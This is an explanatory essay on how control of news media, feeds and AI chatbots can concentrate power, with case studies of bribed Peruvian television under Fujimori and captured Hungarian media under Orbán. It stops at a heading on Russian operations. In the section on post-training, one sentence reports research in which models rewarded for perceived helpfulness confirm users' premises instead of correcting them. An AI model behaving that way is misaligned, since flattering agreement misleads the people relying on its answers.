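# How control of information through AI can concentrate power and weaken democracy

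## What information control and democratic erosion mean

Information control is the power to decide what a large public sees, hears and may say. It can come from ownership, law, money or technical design. For example, a ministry can refuse a broadcaster a licence, a businessman can buy a newspaper, and a technology company can change how its social network ranks posts. Information control is one possible cause of democratic erosion, the gradual weakening of democracy by people already in office, usually without a coup. Elections continue, parliament sits and courts hear cases, but citizens find it harder to learn what the government does or to replace it. AI is relevant because a few companies run the feeds and chatbots through which many people now get news and answers to political questions, and governments can regulate, pay or threaten those companies.

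### Formal and substantive democracy

Political theorists distinguish between a democracy's formal institutions and how it works in practice. Kaldor and Vejvoda (1997), in *Democratization in Central and East European Countries*, applied this distinction to ten post-communist states that hoped to join the European Union. They define formal democracy as a set of rules and institutions, with eight tests: inclusive citizenship, the rule of law, separated powers, elected office-holders, free and fair elections, free expression with alternative sources of information, freedom of association, and civilian control of the army and police. They define substantive democracy as a continuing process that gives individuals the greatest chance to influence the conditions they live in and to join the debate on key decisions. They regard the formal rules as insufficient but indispensable, since regimes that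 promised the substance without the procedures ended in totalitarianism.

Their list treats access to information as part of formal democracy, protected by law. A narrower definition is more useful for studying erosion. It limits formal democracy to the elections, parties, parliament and courts that exist in law. Substantive democracy then covers whether citizens can in practice learn what the government does, discuss it, organise, replace the government and so influence policy.

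Turkey elects its president and parliament in multiparty elections, but its media are restricted. At the 2023 elections ODIHR (2023), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, found that voters had a choice between genuine alternatives, and turnout inside the country in the first round was almost 89 percent. It also found that public broadcasters clearly favoured the ruling parties, and that prosecutions of journalists, blocked websites and a new crime of spreading false information encouraged self-censorship. According to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), most media networks belong to businesses that depend on public tenders or have close ties to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and mainstream outlets often carry identical headlines. Freedom House gave Turkey 32 points out of 100 on its expert-coded index, which adds up specialists'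 judgements on many separate questions.

Two more terms describe the arrangement among the owners who depend on government tenders. Media capture is the control of nominally independent media by a government or its business allies. State–business collusion is an exchange in which officials grant contracts, licences or protection and firms give them influence over information. In Peru under Alberto Fujimori, officials gave cash instead. Capture can happen without collusion, for instance when a regulator fines a station until it changes its coverage and gives its owner nothing in return.

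Turkey is a clear example only up to about 2024, because it has since been losing the formal side of democracy as well. *Turkey's Drift beyond Competitive Authoritarianism* (Çevik, 2026) recounts that in March 2024 the opposition won the nationwide vote in local elections for the first time since Erdoğan's party took power in 2002, despite the government's overwhelming advantage in media access. The authorities then targeted the opposition directly. In March 2025 they arrested Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, days before his party formally chose him as its presidential candidate, and prosecutors later sought up to 2,352 years in prison for him. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye* (2026) reports that on 21 May 2026 an appeal court removed the party's whole leadership and restored the man who had lost the 2023 presidential race, which meant that judges had picked the leader of the opposition.

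### Informational autocracy

Dictators of the twentieth century ruled mostly by fear. In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue that many of their successors run informational autocracies, regimes that keep power mainly by manipulating what people believe about them, with little open violence. Their examples include Vladimir Putin's Russia when they wrote, Hugo Chávez's Venezuela, Alberto Fujimori's Peru and Viktor Orbán's Hungary, with Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore as a forerunner.

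*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) presents a formal model with three players: a ruler, a small informed elite and the general public. The ruler is either competent or incompetent. The elite knows which, but the public has to infer it from its own living standards, state propaganda and whatever the elite manages to say through independent media. If the public concludes that the ruler is incompetent, it overthrows him. To stay in power, an incompetent ruler can spend money on propaganda, censorship, police or buying the elite's silence. But this spending reduces the budget that supports living standards, and falling living standards are themselves a sign of incompetence. Censorship also works only while the public fails to notice it, which is why such rulers prefer to control the media through friendly shareholders or withdrawn advertising contracts rather than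 public bans.

Whether the strategy is worthwhile for a ruler depends on the size of the informed elite and on how easily the state can monopolise the media with current technology. In a highly developed country, there are too many informed people to silence, and democracy is the only stable outcome. In a very poor country, repression often costs the state less. In countries between these extremes, either democracy or informational autocracy can take hold. A technology that made it easier to dominate what ordinary citizens hear would widen this middle range.

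Open repression became rarer among leaders of non-democracies who lasted at least five years. Of those who took power in the 1980s, 62 percent presided over more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 percent of those who started in the 2000s. The share holding more than 1,000 political prisoners at their peak fell from 59 percent for the 1970s cohort to 16 percent for the 2000s cohort. These figures do not show what replaced open repression.

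Gallup's world survey for 2006–2017 gives more direct evidence of the mechanism. Guriev and Treisman used a university degree as a rough marker of the informed elite. Where the press was free, graduates and non-graduates gave the same answers about whether their media had much freedom. The less free the press was, the more sceptical graduates were relative to non-graduates, with a maximum gap of almost eight percentage points. Graduates also approved of their leaders less than non-graduates did in authoritarian states and flawed democracies, and more in consolidated democracies. General discontent does not explain this, since graduates in non-democracies were more satisfied with their lives than other people. However, political knowledge may not be the only reason for these differences, because a degree may also change people's values or their willingness to be frank with a pollster. The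 gap between the two groups also does not show how many people in either group hold a false belief.

Other scholars argue that citizens of such states already detest their rulers but cannot coordinate to remove them, so censorship serves more to keep people apart than to fool them. Guriev and Treisman reply that Putin, Erdoğan and Chávez were each genuinely popular for long periods. Both explanations can be true, in different countries or in the same country in different years, but they require different evidence. If censorship works by fooling people, their beliefs should be mistaken, whereas if it works by keeping them apart, they should hold accurate beliefs that they cannot act on.

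### Persuading, hiding, flooding and deterring

Persuasion gives people claims or arguments that change their judgement. Guriev and Treisman note that when Russia's economy turned down, Kremlin spokesmen blamed foreign enemies for the bad news instead of censoring it, with some success. Hiding information removes facts that people would have used to form a judgement. Turkey blocked more than 311,000 web addresses in 2024, according to a count that Freedom House cites, and a communications agency imposed 82 percent of the blocks without a court order.

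Flooding buries facts under unreliable material, though the facts remain available. *AI and Democratic Citizenship* (Giovanola, 2026) uses the term "epistemic flood" for more plausible but unreliable material than citizens, journalists and institutions can check. Generative AI makes this material cheaper to produce. A flood can succeed without convincing anyone if people stop trying to find out what is true.

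Deterrence discourages people from speaking but may not change what they believe. In May 2025 Turkish police arrested a lawyer over a post that questioned whether the president was "in his right mind". People who read about the arrest could keep their opinion of the president, but they learned that publishing it might get them arrested. An opinion survey may show successful persuasion, but it will not show deterrence, or will record it as support when frightened people give the safe answer.

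### How feeds and chatbots work, and where people can steer them

A feed algorithm is the software that selects and orders the posts each user of a platform sees. Typically, the software first gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers. A statistical model trained on past behaviour then estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to or share each post. The software multiplies each estimate by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results to give each post a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

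Suppose a calm post has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, while an angry post's chances are 4 percent and 5 percent. If likes and replies both carry a weight of 1, the calm post scores 0.11 and the angry one 0.09, so the calm post comes first. If the weight on replies rises to 10, the scores become 0.20 and 0.54, and the angry post comes first even though no one has written or deleted anything.

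A company can steer what users see by changing the weights, altering which posts become candidates, adding a bonus or penalty for particular accounts or topics, or removing posts outright. Outsiders who can't access the software can manipulate its inputs, using fake accounts to like and share a post until the model treats it as popular. Comparing feeds with a neighbour reveals little, because every user's feed differs anyway. Proving that a feed has been steered usually requires the company's code or internal records, or an experiment that randomly assigns people to different feeds.

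A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a mathematical function that takes text and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers build it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts existing text well. To answer a question, the software picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats. The resulting answer is fluent, and its content about a president or a massacre depends heavily on how people shaped the system at several stages.

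An AI model first learns from text called its training data. State-coordinated media is news that a government scripts or selects, whether or not readers know it. If such media makes up most of the online text in a language, the model will tend to repeat the government's account, even if its developer never intended this. A government or propaganda network can also publish material in bulk, hoping that developers will collect it for training.

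In post-training, the developer adjusts how the trained model answers, often by having people or other models rate sample replies and reinforcing the preferred ones. The raters' instructions can favour a political line. Slant can also arise without a political aim. Giovanola points to research in which methods that reward perceived helpfulness produce models that confirm users' premises instead of correcting them.

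After a model is trained, its operator can add hidden instructions before the user's first question, telling the model which tone to take, which sources to trust or which subjects to avoid. The operator can change these instructions in minutes without retraining the model. If a chatbot searches the web, the operator can also influence its answers by choosing which sites it may consult. The bluntest method is to withhold answers, either by teaching the model during post-training to decline a topic or by using a separate filter to delete an answer before it appears. A government that controls none of these stages can still restrict access, as a Turkish court did in September 2025 when it banned access to the X account of the chatbot Grok.

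A slanted answer alone is not enough to show who is responsible, because the slant may come from an order, a commercial decision, an accident of the training data or the wording of the question.

### The causal chain

Several writers expect AI to help turn control of information into political power. In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, Jackson and Woolley (2025) predict that AI may concentrate wealth and power until only a façade of democracy remains. Giovanola describes a sequence in which a corrupted information environment leads to social fragmentation, then concentrated power, then shrinking civic freedoms, until all this seems normal. These arguments describe what could happen. Testing them against cases is easier if the claim is split into five links, each of which can fail separately.

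1. **An actor gains control of a channel.** Contracts, payment records, ownership filings, court orders and leaked instructions can confirm this, and so can a change in a feed or chatbot that investigators trace to a decision. Ownership alone is weak evidence, since an owner may leave editors alone. The link breaks if the outlet goes on publishing what its supposed controller dislikes. In 2023 ODIHR found private Turkish media that favoured the opposition.

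2. **What people see changes.** Researchers can compare content before and after the takeover, or with similar outlets that changed no hands, and then check who actually watched or read it. Audiences can escape. Guriev and Treisman cite research from China in which outright blocking of websites drove users to get round the censorship, whereas slowing the sites down did not.

3. **People's beliefs change, or their ability to coordinate does.** The usual trap is that a government's supporters choose its media, so viewers and non-viewers differed from the start. Random assignment solves this; so, less neatly, does an accident such as the reach of a transmitter. Evidence on coordination lies in protests and tactical voting. Here Turkey's 2024 result counts against the chain: by Çevik's account the opposition parties' alliance had collapsed, and voters converged on the strongest challenger anyway.

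4. **Officials become harder to remove or restrain.** Confirmation would be elections that turn on the altered beliefs, or scandals that end without resignations because few people heard of them. Small effects shrink further on the way. If a captured station reaches a third of voters and changes the vote of one in fifty of those, it moves fewer than one vote in a hundred, which decides a close race and no other. Jailed rivals, biased electoral rules and a good economy also keep governments in office, and an analyst has to rule them out before crediting the media.

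5. **Officials use that freedom to gain more control.** The order of events is the test: first courts, voters or parliament lose their hold, and then come the new media law, the friendly regulator or the next takeover. If control stays where it was, or a later government reverses it, the loop has not closed. Tighter control can also follow from failure. Turkey's rulers moved against the opposition's candidate and leadership after their media advantage had failed to win them an election, which looks less like the reward of successful persuasion than a substitute for it.

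## Peru, 1998–2000: what it cost to buy the television news

In the 1990s Peru had regular elections, opposition parties, courts and a privately owned press. Vladimiro Montesinos, the country's intelligence chief, bribed people in all of these institutions on behalf of President Alberto Fujimori. Fujimori had won the 1990 election as an outsider without a party. He became popular as inflation fell from over 7,000 percent to 10 percent and the authorities captured the leader of the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. In 1992 he closed Congress and suspended the constitution, then restored elections and won a second term in 1995. By 1998 Montesinos was working to get him a third term, although the constitution limited presidents to two in a row.

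Montesinos documented his bribes by making the recipients sign contracts and receipts and by filming many of the meetings. The tapes proved the guilt of everyone on them, and President Fujimori could not safely dismiss Montesinos because they could bring him down too. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) compiled a price list of the bribes from transcripts of 66 meetings, a set of receipts, the reports of congressional investigators and their own interviews. The list has gaps because Congress had released only a fraction of the more than 1,600 tapes it held. Some of the sums also rest on the word of Montesinos or his bookkeeper.

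### What judges, legislators and broadcasters received

In the April 2000 election, Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, ten short of a majority. Montesinos bribed twelve opposition members to join the party and five more to stay in their own parties as informants. Most took between $5,000 and $20,000 a month. A legislator's official salary was about $4,500 a month, plus the same amount for expenses. The bribes to senior judges were mostly $5,000 to $10,000 a month, two or three times their salaries. Montesinos paid the owners of Channel 4, which had the largest audience, $1.5 million a month.

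| Recipients | Typical monthly payment | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000–10,000 | About $250,000 |
| Legislators | $5,000–20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Owners of the main television channels | $500,000–1.5 million | More than $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess, since McMillan and Zoido had no figures for 26 of those involved. They also give conflicting figures for Channel 5, a monthly sum close to Channel 2's $500,000 in one place and a $9 million contract in another. On either figure, television cost several times as much as the judges and legislators combined.

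The Channel 2 contract gave Montesinos full control of the news for $500,000 a month, due at the start of each month. The channel gave him a letter of credit for the same amount, which he would destroy once the channel had met its obligations. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1 percent a day, rising to 5 percent after a week. The owners had to let him review each day's news before it aired. They needed his written approval to broadcast anything about candidates for president or Congress, or any programme that touched on politics, even implicitly.

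A court would probably not have enforced the contract, since it was for a bribe. Montesinos kept the only copy, which calls him just "the Contractor". He relied on monthly instalments, which gave the owners a reason to keep obeying, and on each side's ability to ruin the other. On one tape he describes meeting the owners every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news. He also exaggerated when he boasted that each channel cost him $2 million a month, so his account of his own power needs corroboration.

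Montesinos often gave broadcasters favours instead of money. Channels 2 and 4 owed a bank about $13 million, and he fixed a tax problem for the bank's managing director in return for refinancing the debt. The owner of Channel 13 dismissed a popular commentator in exchange for business help and favourable treatment in court. The state, by then Peru's biggest advertiser, steered extra money to friendly outlets. Most broadcasters also owed back taxes, which made the state their main creditor, according to *Peru Elections 2000*, the final report of NDI and the Carter Center, two American organisations that monitored the vote. Many observers thought that broadcasters kept opposition candidates off the air because they feared the government would call in these debts.

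Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, had refused to cooperate. In 1997 his channel reported on torture inside the intelligence service and on Montesinos's unexplained income. The government stripped Ivcher, who was born in Israel, of his Peruvian citizenship, and the law did not allow foreigners to own a television channel. A compliant judge handed control to the minority shareholders who later signed the contract. Ivcher said afterwards that he had turned down $19 million for a veto over his news. The seizure also hurt the government, leading to street protests in Lima and a condemnation from the US House of Representatives. Fujimori pulled Peru out of the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights after the court took up the case.

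### Why television cost more than judges

Television owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars a month would not have tempted them. But their channels were deep in debt, and McMillan and Zoido doubt that wealth explains the whole difference in bribes. They point first to bargaining power. Montesinos needed a majority in Congress and three of the five Supreme Court judges, and more legislators and judges were willing to take bribes than he needed. If one legislator asked too much, he could go to another. He could not replace a channel, because a single popular station that broadcast a damaging story could hurt him even if he had bought all the others.

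Television also had more power to bring the public into the streets. A broadcast that millions watch helps citizens coordinate, because each viewer learns about the abuse and knows that millions of others have too. Judges and opposition politicians also depend on this publicity. When one of Fujimori's rivals held a press conference that no broadcast channel showed, Montesinos remarked that it "never existed".

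McMillan and Zoido treat the size of the bribes as a measure of how strongly each institution could restrain the government, and conclude that television was the strongest check. The bribes are good evidence of what Montesinos feared and how hard the owners could bargain, but weaker evidence of how television affected voters, because he was spending public and stolen money and could have overpaid.

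### What viewers saw and how they voted

There is separate evidence that the channels delivered the coverage they were paid for. *Television and Neopopulism in Latin America* (Boas, 2005) cites an analysis of Channel 4's news in the last months before the April 2000 vote. The analysis classed 97 percent of the airtime about Fujimori as positive and all of the airtime about his three main rivals as negative.

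Boas then examined how watching the news related to voting, using a survey of 400 residents of Lima and neighbouring Callao taken a month before the election. Controlling for age, sex, education and social class, he estimated that a typical person who never watched broadcast news had a 14 percent probability of supporting Fujimori, compared with 62 percent for one who watched daily. The estimate is based on only 111 people, because the interviewers often failed to record social class, and it is significant only at the 10 percent level. When social class is left out, the sample nearly triples and the result becomes stronger.

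However, Fujimori's critics may have switched off news that insulted their candidates. Boas replies that viewers had little choice between channels because all of them leaned the same way, but he accepts that some may have stopped watching television news. For the 2001 election, when the same stations treated the candidates evenly, he found no significant link between watching the news and voting for any of the leading candidates. This result makes it less likely that regular news viewers preferred a certain kind of politician. But critics may still have switched off in 2000, and the 48-point gap is probably too large for the coverage alone to explain.

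Even with this coverage, Fujimori fell just short of the 50 percent he needed to win in the first round. His main opponent, Alejandro Toledo, boycotted the run-off because the authorities refused to postpone it and fix the problems observers had found. Fujimori, effectively unopposed, officially got about 51 percent of the votes cast. NDI (2001) later stated that his government had committed election fraud. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the television bribes achieved, though it does show that they did not produce a safe majority.

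### The channel he did not buy

Montesinos did not buy off Canal N, a cable news channel that the owners of the newspaper *El Comercio* had launched in 1999. Most Peruvians could not afford it, and it had only tens of thousands of subscribers. On tape he scoffed at *El Comercio*'s print run of 80,000 and said he worried instead about Channel 4, which reached 2 million people. He may also have had no chance of buying off Canal N, because one family had controlled *El Comercio* since 1898, the business was sound and the owners valued its reputation.

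The authorities put pressure on both outlets instead. In February 2000 *El Comercio* reported that Fujimori's coalition had forged more than a million signatures to register him as a candidate. Prosecutors then tried to transfer the newspaper to minority shareholders who supported the president, according to *Attacks on the Press 2000* (2001), the annual survey of the Committee to Protect Journalists. The case eventually failed. The elections board fined Canal N about $84,000 because a guest had mentioned opinion polls during a live discussion. In July some 100,000 people marched in Lima around Fujimori's inauguration. Canal N covered the protest, while the other stations showed only the ceremony.

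A tape that Montesinos's bookkeeper stole from his office ended the regime. It showed Montesinos paying Alberto Kouri, a legislator from Toledo's party, $15,000 to change sides. On 14 September 2000 an opposition politician played it at a press conference. Montesinos told the television owners to play the story down and warned that if he fell, they would too. Canal N broadcast the tape repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. The other channels then showed it too, perhaps because so many people already knew about it.

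Two days later Fujimori announced new elections in which he would not run, and said he would dismantle the intelligence service. In November, after the opposition gained control of Congress, he faxed his resignation from a hotel in Tokyo. Congress refused it and declared him morally unfit for office. Ivcher had his channel back by the end of the year.

The tape alone does not explain this. The economy had grown by only 1.2 percent a year since 1998, and the election had already brought crowds into the streets. McMillan and Zoido compare Peru with Ukraine, where in 2000 an opposition politician released recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate voting. Thousands protested, but Kuchma waited them out. Peru's independent newspapers had reported corruption for years, but Montesinos could deny it and accuse his accusers. He could hardly do that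 once people had watched him hand over the money. Many Peruvians had long suspected their government of corruption, so the broadcast may have worked as much by showing them that everyone now knew as by changing their minds.

### A model of what silence costs

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, turned the bargaining problem into a formal model. It has four steps:

1. A ruler is either good or bad, and voters cannot yet tell which. If the ruler is bad, there is some chance that the media obtain proof. All outlets then have the same proof, and none can invent it.
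2. The ruler knows what they have found and offers each outlet a payment to keep quiet.
3. Each outlet accepts or refuses. Those that publish share the audience revenue from the story, *a*, equally, so an outlet that publishes alone keeps all of it.
4. Voters remove the ruler if any outlet publishes the proof, and otherwise keep him. Staying in office is worth *r* to him.

One published report is enough to inform the voters, so the ruler gains nothing by silencing only some of the outlets and buys either all of them or none. An outlet that receives an offer can therefore expect the others to accept theirs. If it refuses, it will be the only one with the story and will earn the full *a*, so it will not accept less. Silencing all *n* outlets therefore costs *n* × *a*, and the ruler pays only if that is no more than *r*.

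Suppose five separately owned outlets have the same story, which would earn 10 million for an outlet that published it alone, or 2 million for each if all five published. To keep the story out of the news, a ruler would have to pay each outlet 10 million, or 50 million in total, because once the other four have agreed to stay silent, the fifth can earn 10 million by publishing. If one person owned all five, the story would earn that owner only 10 million however the audience divided, so a bribe of 10 million would be enough. A ruler who values office at 30 million would therefore bribe the single owner but not the five separate ones.

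Favours can cost a ruler less than cash bribes. Besley and Prat include a transaction cost, the amount the ruler must give up for an owner to receive a benefit worth 1. It may be high for cash bribes because they risk prosecution, and it can be low for a licence or public contract because taxpayers or competitors bear most of the expense. If, in the same example, the ruler can give each owner a contract worth 10 million at a cost to himself of only 1 million, he buys all five for 5 million. Having many owners is then little protection if they all have other businesses that depend on the state. Besley and Prat give the example of Italy, where the carmaker Fiat controlled two of the three main national newspapers and stood to gain from import limits, subsidies for car buyers and road building. They expect private companies with many shareholders to be the hardest to influence, and think foreign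 owners may be harder to influence than domestic ones.

A president can also offer outlets exclusive interviews in return for dropping a story. An interview is worth less the more outlets get one, so this also becomes harder as the number of outlets grows. High start-up costs make capture easier because they keep that number down.

As a rough check, Besley and Prat compared 88 countries. Where the state held at least 30 percent of the market among the top five newspapers, corruption was higher and the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, against 5.2 years elsewhere. They say these figures do not show cause, and a ruler who stays in office for a long time has more opportunity to take over newspapers.

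Peru fits the account of bargaining in Besley and Prat's model, but Ivcher's case does not, because the model's ruler can only make offers and cannot seize a station. The ruler also cannot spread lies, as Peru's tabloids did for Montesinos at $3,000 to $4,000 per front-page headline. The basic model assumes that any outlet that publishes informs every voter. In Peru, Canal N and the independent newspapers published damaging reports for months while the government survived, so an outlet's reach and the strength of its proof also matter. Besley and Prat say their results do not depend on this assumption, and they offer a version in which only some voters learn the news.

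The outlets in the model care only about money. In practice, an owner who wants the ruler gone may refuse any bribe, and one who supports him may stay silent without being paid. In an earlier version of the paper, Besley and Prat found that political division among outlets can make capture more expensive if voters are willing to switch to an outlet they do not normally use. The model also has no separate category for foreign media that earn nothing in the country and want nothing from its government.

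The formula also leaves out ordinary people who publish online. Many of them expect no income from their posts, so the formula gives no price for their silence, and no ruler could negotiate with millions of them one at a time. But if they all post through one company's network, a ruler may only need to make a deal with that company, which is again the problem of a single owner.

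## Hungary, 2010–2026: a captured media system that lost an election

Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister from 1998 to 2002, returned to power in 2010 when his party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament. That was enough to change the constitution without other parties' votes, and Fidesz won the same majority in the next three elections. During those years the government and its business allies took over most of Hungary's news industry. Montesinos had paid Peru's broadcasters secretly, often in cash, but Fidesz mostly used laws, takeovers and public contracts, so much of the evidence is in company accounts and official records. Fidesz lost the April 2026 election by more than 14 percentage points, with this system still in place.

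### How Fidesz and its allies took over the news

Fidesz first took control of the media regulator. A 2010 media law created a five-member Media Council that awards radio frequencies, rules on media mergers and oversees the public broadcaster. Appointing members takes a two-thirds vote in parliament. Fidesz had the votes and filled all five seats (Nemeth, *Media Capture Monitoring Report*, 2025). Before the 2022 election, the council's chair resigned early, and Fidesz appointed a successor whose nine-year term would continue whoever won.

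The council also controls the top appointments in public broadcasting. Staff there say they need special approval to cover some subjects, such as human rights movements. Parliament gave public media 165 billion forints for 2025, more than double the 2010 budget. In 2025, up to mid-September, the council examined 12 complaints about public media and dropped 11. In the remaining case it fined the broadcaster 100,000 forints, less than €300, for airing, without any reply, calls for violence against members of a political party.

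Orbán's allies bought private outlets, and state-owned banks gave them cheap or even free loans for the purchases, according to the investigative reporter Szabolcs Panyi in *Viktor Orbán built a ‘propaganda machine.’ Hungary’s next leader must dismantle it*. Some owners gave in to the government before anyone bought them out. In 2014 András Pethő, a reporter at the popular news site Origo, wrote about a minister's lavish expenses. By his account, the chief executive tried to have the story killed, although it was true, to stay on good terms with the government. Origo's editor resigned some months later, and Pethő left to found the investigative outlet Direkt36.

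In November 2018 nearly all the pro-government owners pooled their newspapers, stations and websites in one body, the Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA, from its Hungarian initials). Their giving up so many outlets at once suggests that they had held them more for Fidesz than for profit. The government declared the merger a matter of national strategic interest, which prevented the competition authority and the Media Council from examining it. In 2011, by contrast, the council had blocked a merger of two foreign publishers, Axel Springer and Ringier. They had to sell a large part of their portfolio, and much of it ended up with investors friendly to Fidesz.

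According to Telex's *Fidesz-friendly media outlets did not necessarily need readers to attract billions* (2026), KESMA's publishing company employed some 2,000 people, ran nearly 500 outlets and cost about 50 billion forints (€138 million) a year. The television company TV2 stayed outside the KESMA foundation but belonged first to a government commissioner and later to Lőrinc Mészáros, a childhood friend of Orbán's and the richest man in Hungary.

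### Advertising as payment

The state paid for much of this by buying advertisements. One government office, under the minister Antal Rogán, ran the advertising of ministries and state-owned companies. From 2018 it gave all the work to agencies owned by one businessman, Gyula Balásy, who placed the advertisements and took a commission. *Sovereignist Media Policy* (Barki, Horváth and colleagues, 2025), a study for the watchdog Mérték Media Monitor, reports that the state spent 1,360 billion forints on communication through this office between 2015 and early 2024, about €3.8 billion at the 2026 exchange rate. Only part of that money reached the media. Two Hungarian media companies that complained to the European Commission in 2025 estimated that pro-government outlets had received €1.1 billion between 2015 and 2023. The companies competed with those outlets, so their estimate should be treated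 with some caution.

After a long freedom-of-information lawsuit, the investigative group Átlátszó obtained records of nearly 400 campaigns that Rogán's ministry paid for between January 2020 and March 2024. Telex used them to examine three small outlets that had stayed outside KESMA. One, the weekly *Demokrata*, prints about 8,000 copies and has about 15,000 online readers a day. Advertising experts told Telex that the ministry had paid it at least ten times a realistic price, even after a 50 percent discount. Another, *Magyar Hírlap*, charged the ministry the same whether it had 10,000 daily readers or 100,000. The ministry supplied roughly half of the revenue of each outlet's publisher.

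This made no commercial sense, but it made the outlets dependent on the government. Under Besley and Prat's model, it was also a cheap way for the government to pay them, because taxpayers bore the cost. Some of the payments may have bought no influence and look more like enrichment than propaganda. The tabloid site twn.hu, majority-owned by Rogán's former wife, had few readers and a profit margin above 80 percent. Rogán's office paid it 10,000 forints per thousand views of an advertisement, while automated systems in August 2026 charged between 15 and 75 forints.

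Critical outlets lost advertising. When the national lottery stopped buying airtime on Klubrádió, a talk station, private companies followed. The station lost its national frequency and went off air in 2021, though it survives on donations. The government also bought advertisements in some critical outlets, which gave them income it could withdraw. Governments before Orbán's used state advertising too, but according to Mertek Media Monitor, a significant share of it went to media without party ties in 2006 and even in 2010.

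### What share of the media did the government control?

A figure of 78 percent often appears in descriptions of Hungary. It comes from Mertek Media Monitor's *Fidesz friendly media dominate everywhere* (2019), which added up the 2017 revenues of the main companies in news and public affairs. KESMA alone had nearly 39 percent of the private market, and all pro-government companies together had 64 percent. With the public broadcaster's budget included, the total came to 77.8 percent. Barki and colleagues made a similar calculation for 2024:

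| Type of media | Revenue in 2024 (billion forints) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public broadcaster | 142.1 | 37.5% |
| Pro-government | 135.5 | 35.8% |
| Independent | 89.3 | 23.6% |
| "Grey zone" | 11.9 | 3.1% |

The grey zone consists of outlets that don't publish propaganda, and sometimes publish good journalism, but whose owners or income depend on the state. Barki and colleagues think the government could at least tell these outlets which topics to avoid.

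These are shares of money, so they are a poor guide to how many people watched or read each outlet. The state also inflates the pro-government share by overpaying for its advertisements. Almost two-thirds of the independent share belongs to a single company, the commercial broadcaster RTL.

Measured by audience, Fidesz's control of the media looks less complete. While Orbán was still in power, Daily News Hungary's *More media outlets critical of Hungarian government* reported a think tank's finding that 71 percent of adults got information from sources critical of the government and 64 percent from sources friendly to it. The think tank classed 37 of 53 online platforms as critical, but only 12 of 33 broadcasters. Using a critical source now and then is not the same as relying on it, and an elderly villager with two television channels had less access to critical news than a student in Budapest.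 Still, these figures show that Fidesz had not cut the country off from critical news. Euromedia Ownership Monitor's *Hungary* (2025) describes two parallel media systems, one dependent on the government and one on the market.

There is better evidence that the outlets on the government's side did as it wished. The day before the European and local elections of June 2024, the regional papers' websites all ran the same interview with Orbán, in which he said "war" 23 times. That May, public television aired Fidesz advertising as a news report, was fined, and did it again within days.

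A scandal in February 2024 tested how much the system could hide. The news site 444 and other independent outlets reported that President Katalin Novák, an Orbán ally, had pardoned a man who had helped cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. Many pro-government outlets kept silent for a week, but thousands of people protested, and Novák and Judit Varga, a former justice minister, resigned. Varga's former husband, Péter Magyar, until then a Fidesz insider, went on the YouTube channel Partizán and attacked the government over the affair and over the government's overpriced communication contracts. The interview has had more than 2.7 million views in a country of fewer than ten million people. Within months, Magyar's new party, Tisza, won 30 percent of Hungary's vote for the European Parliament.

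Partizán and 444 together earned about 2.5 billion forints in 2024, less than 1 percent of the revenue in the table. Like Canal N in Peru, they were too small to matter much as businesses, but anyone with a phone could watch Partizán.

### Who made the AI videos

By 2025 Fidesz and its allies had moved much of their campaigning to Facebook and YouTube, and much of what they posted there was AI-generated. The most active producer was the National Resistance Movement, formally a private group. Telex's *Fidesz and AI* (2025) found that the group had bought tens of millions of views for its AI videos through Facebook advertisements, with money of unexplained origin. One video showed Magyar sailing down a river in a plastic bathtub with the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The owner of Megafon, a network of pro-government influencers, then acquired the group, according to Telex's *Fidesz's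 campaign levels up* (2025). One of the group's founders later stood for parliament on Fidesz's list, which makes its independence hard to believe.

Others acted openly. In January 2026 Fidesz's Budapest branch posted a video in which a little girl waits for her father while soldiers execute him at the front. It had 714,000 views on the branch's page and another 842,000 on the party's main page. Orbán shared a National Resistance Movement video in which the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, phones Magyar and orders him to send money to Ukraine. In the caption, quoted in Daily News Hungary's *Orbán campaigns with AI video*, he admitted that AI had made it but said it could become reality after the election.

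Nobody was likely to mistake the bathtub scene for a real event, and the fact-checking site Lakmusz thought the same of the phone call and the execution. In *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a briefing for the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), Lakmusz judged that most of the AI material was unlikely to deceive people but could still frighten them. Some items were more realistic. Fidesz's campaign director, Balázs Orbán, posted a video in which an AI-generated Magyar described a pension policy that Magyar had never proposed. The tabloid *Ripost* published an AI-generated photograph of Ukrainian bank couriers whom Hungarian police had stopped. It made them look like gangsters and showed far more cash than they had carried.

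Older methods mattered at least as much as AI. Fidesz's youth wing cut the beginning off a sentence in which a Tisza politician argued against conscription, so that he seemed to demand it. The misquotation then appeared in a government pamphlet for pensioners. A false Tisza programme, with tax rises and a levy on cats and dogs, reached the news site Index. The media researcher Konrad Bleyer-Simon told Desmarais (2026), in *‘Fabricating proof’*, that Orbán's party had forged and leaked it. *Hungary’s 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, reports that AI wrote the document and that every household received a newspaper about it even though a court had ruled against the claims.

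The opposition also misled voters, on a smaller scale. Tisza's programme misused statistics to suggest that some prices had risen 15- to 24-fold since 2010. A media outlet with ties to another opposition party, the Democratic Coalition, made lifelike AI-generated interviews with Hungarians abroad to stir up anger at their right to vote by post. Fülöp and Teczár, fact-checkers at Lakmusz, say in *Orbán's Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation is Not a Political Magic Trick* (2026) that they applied one standard to all parties and found the government side's falsehoods more serious and far more widely repeated.

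### Russian operations

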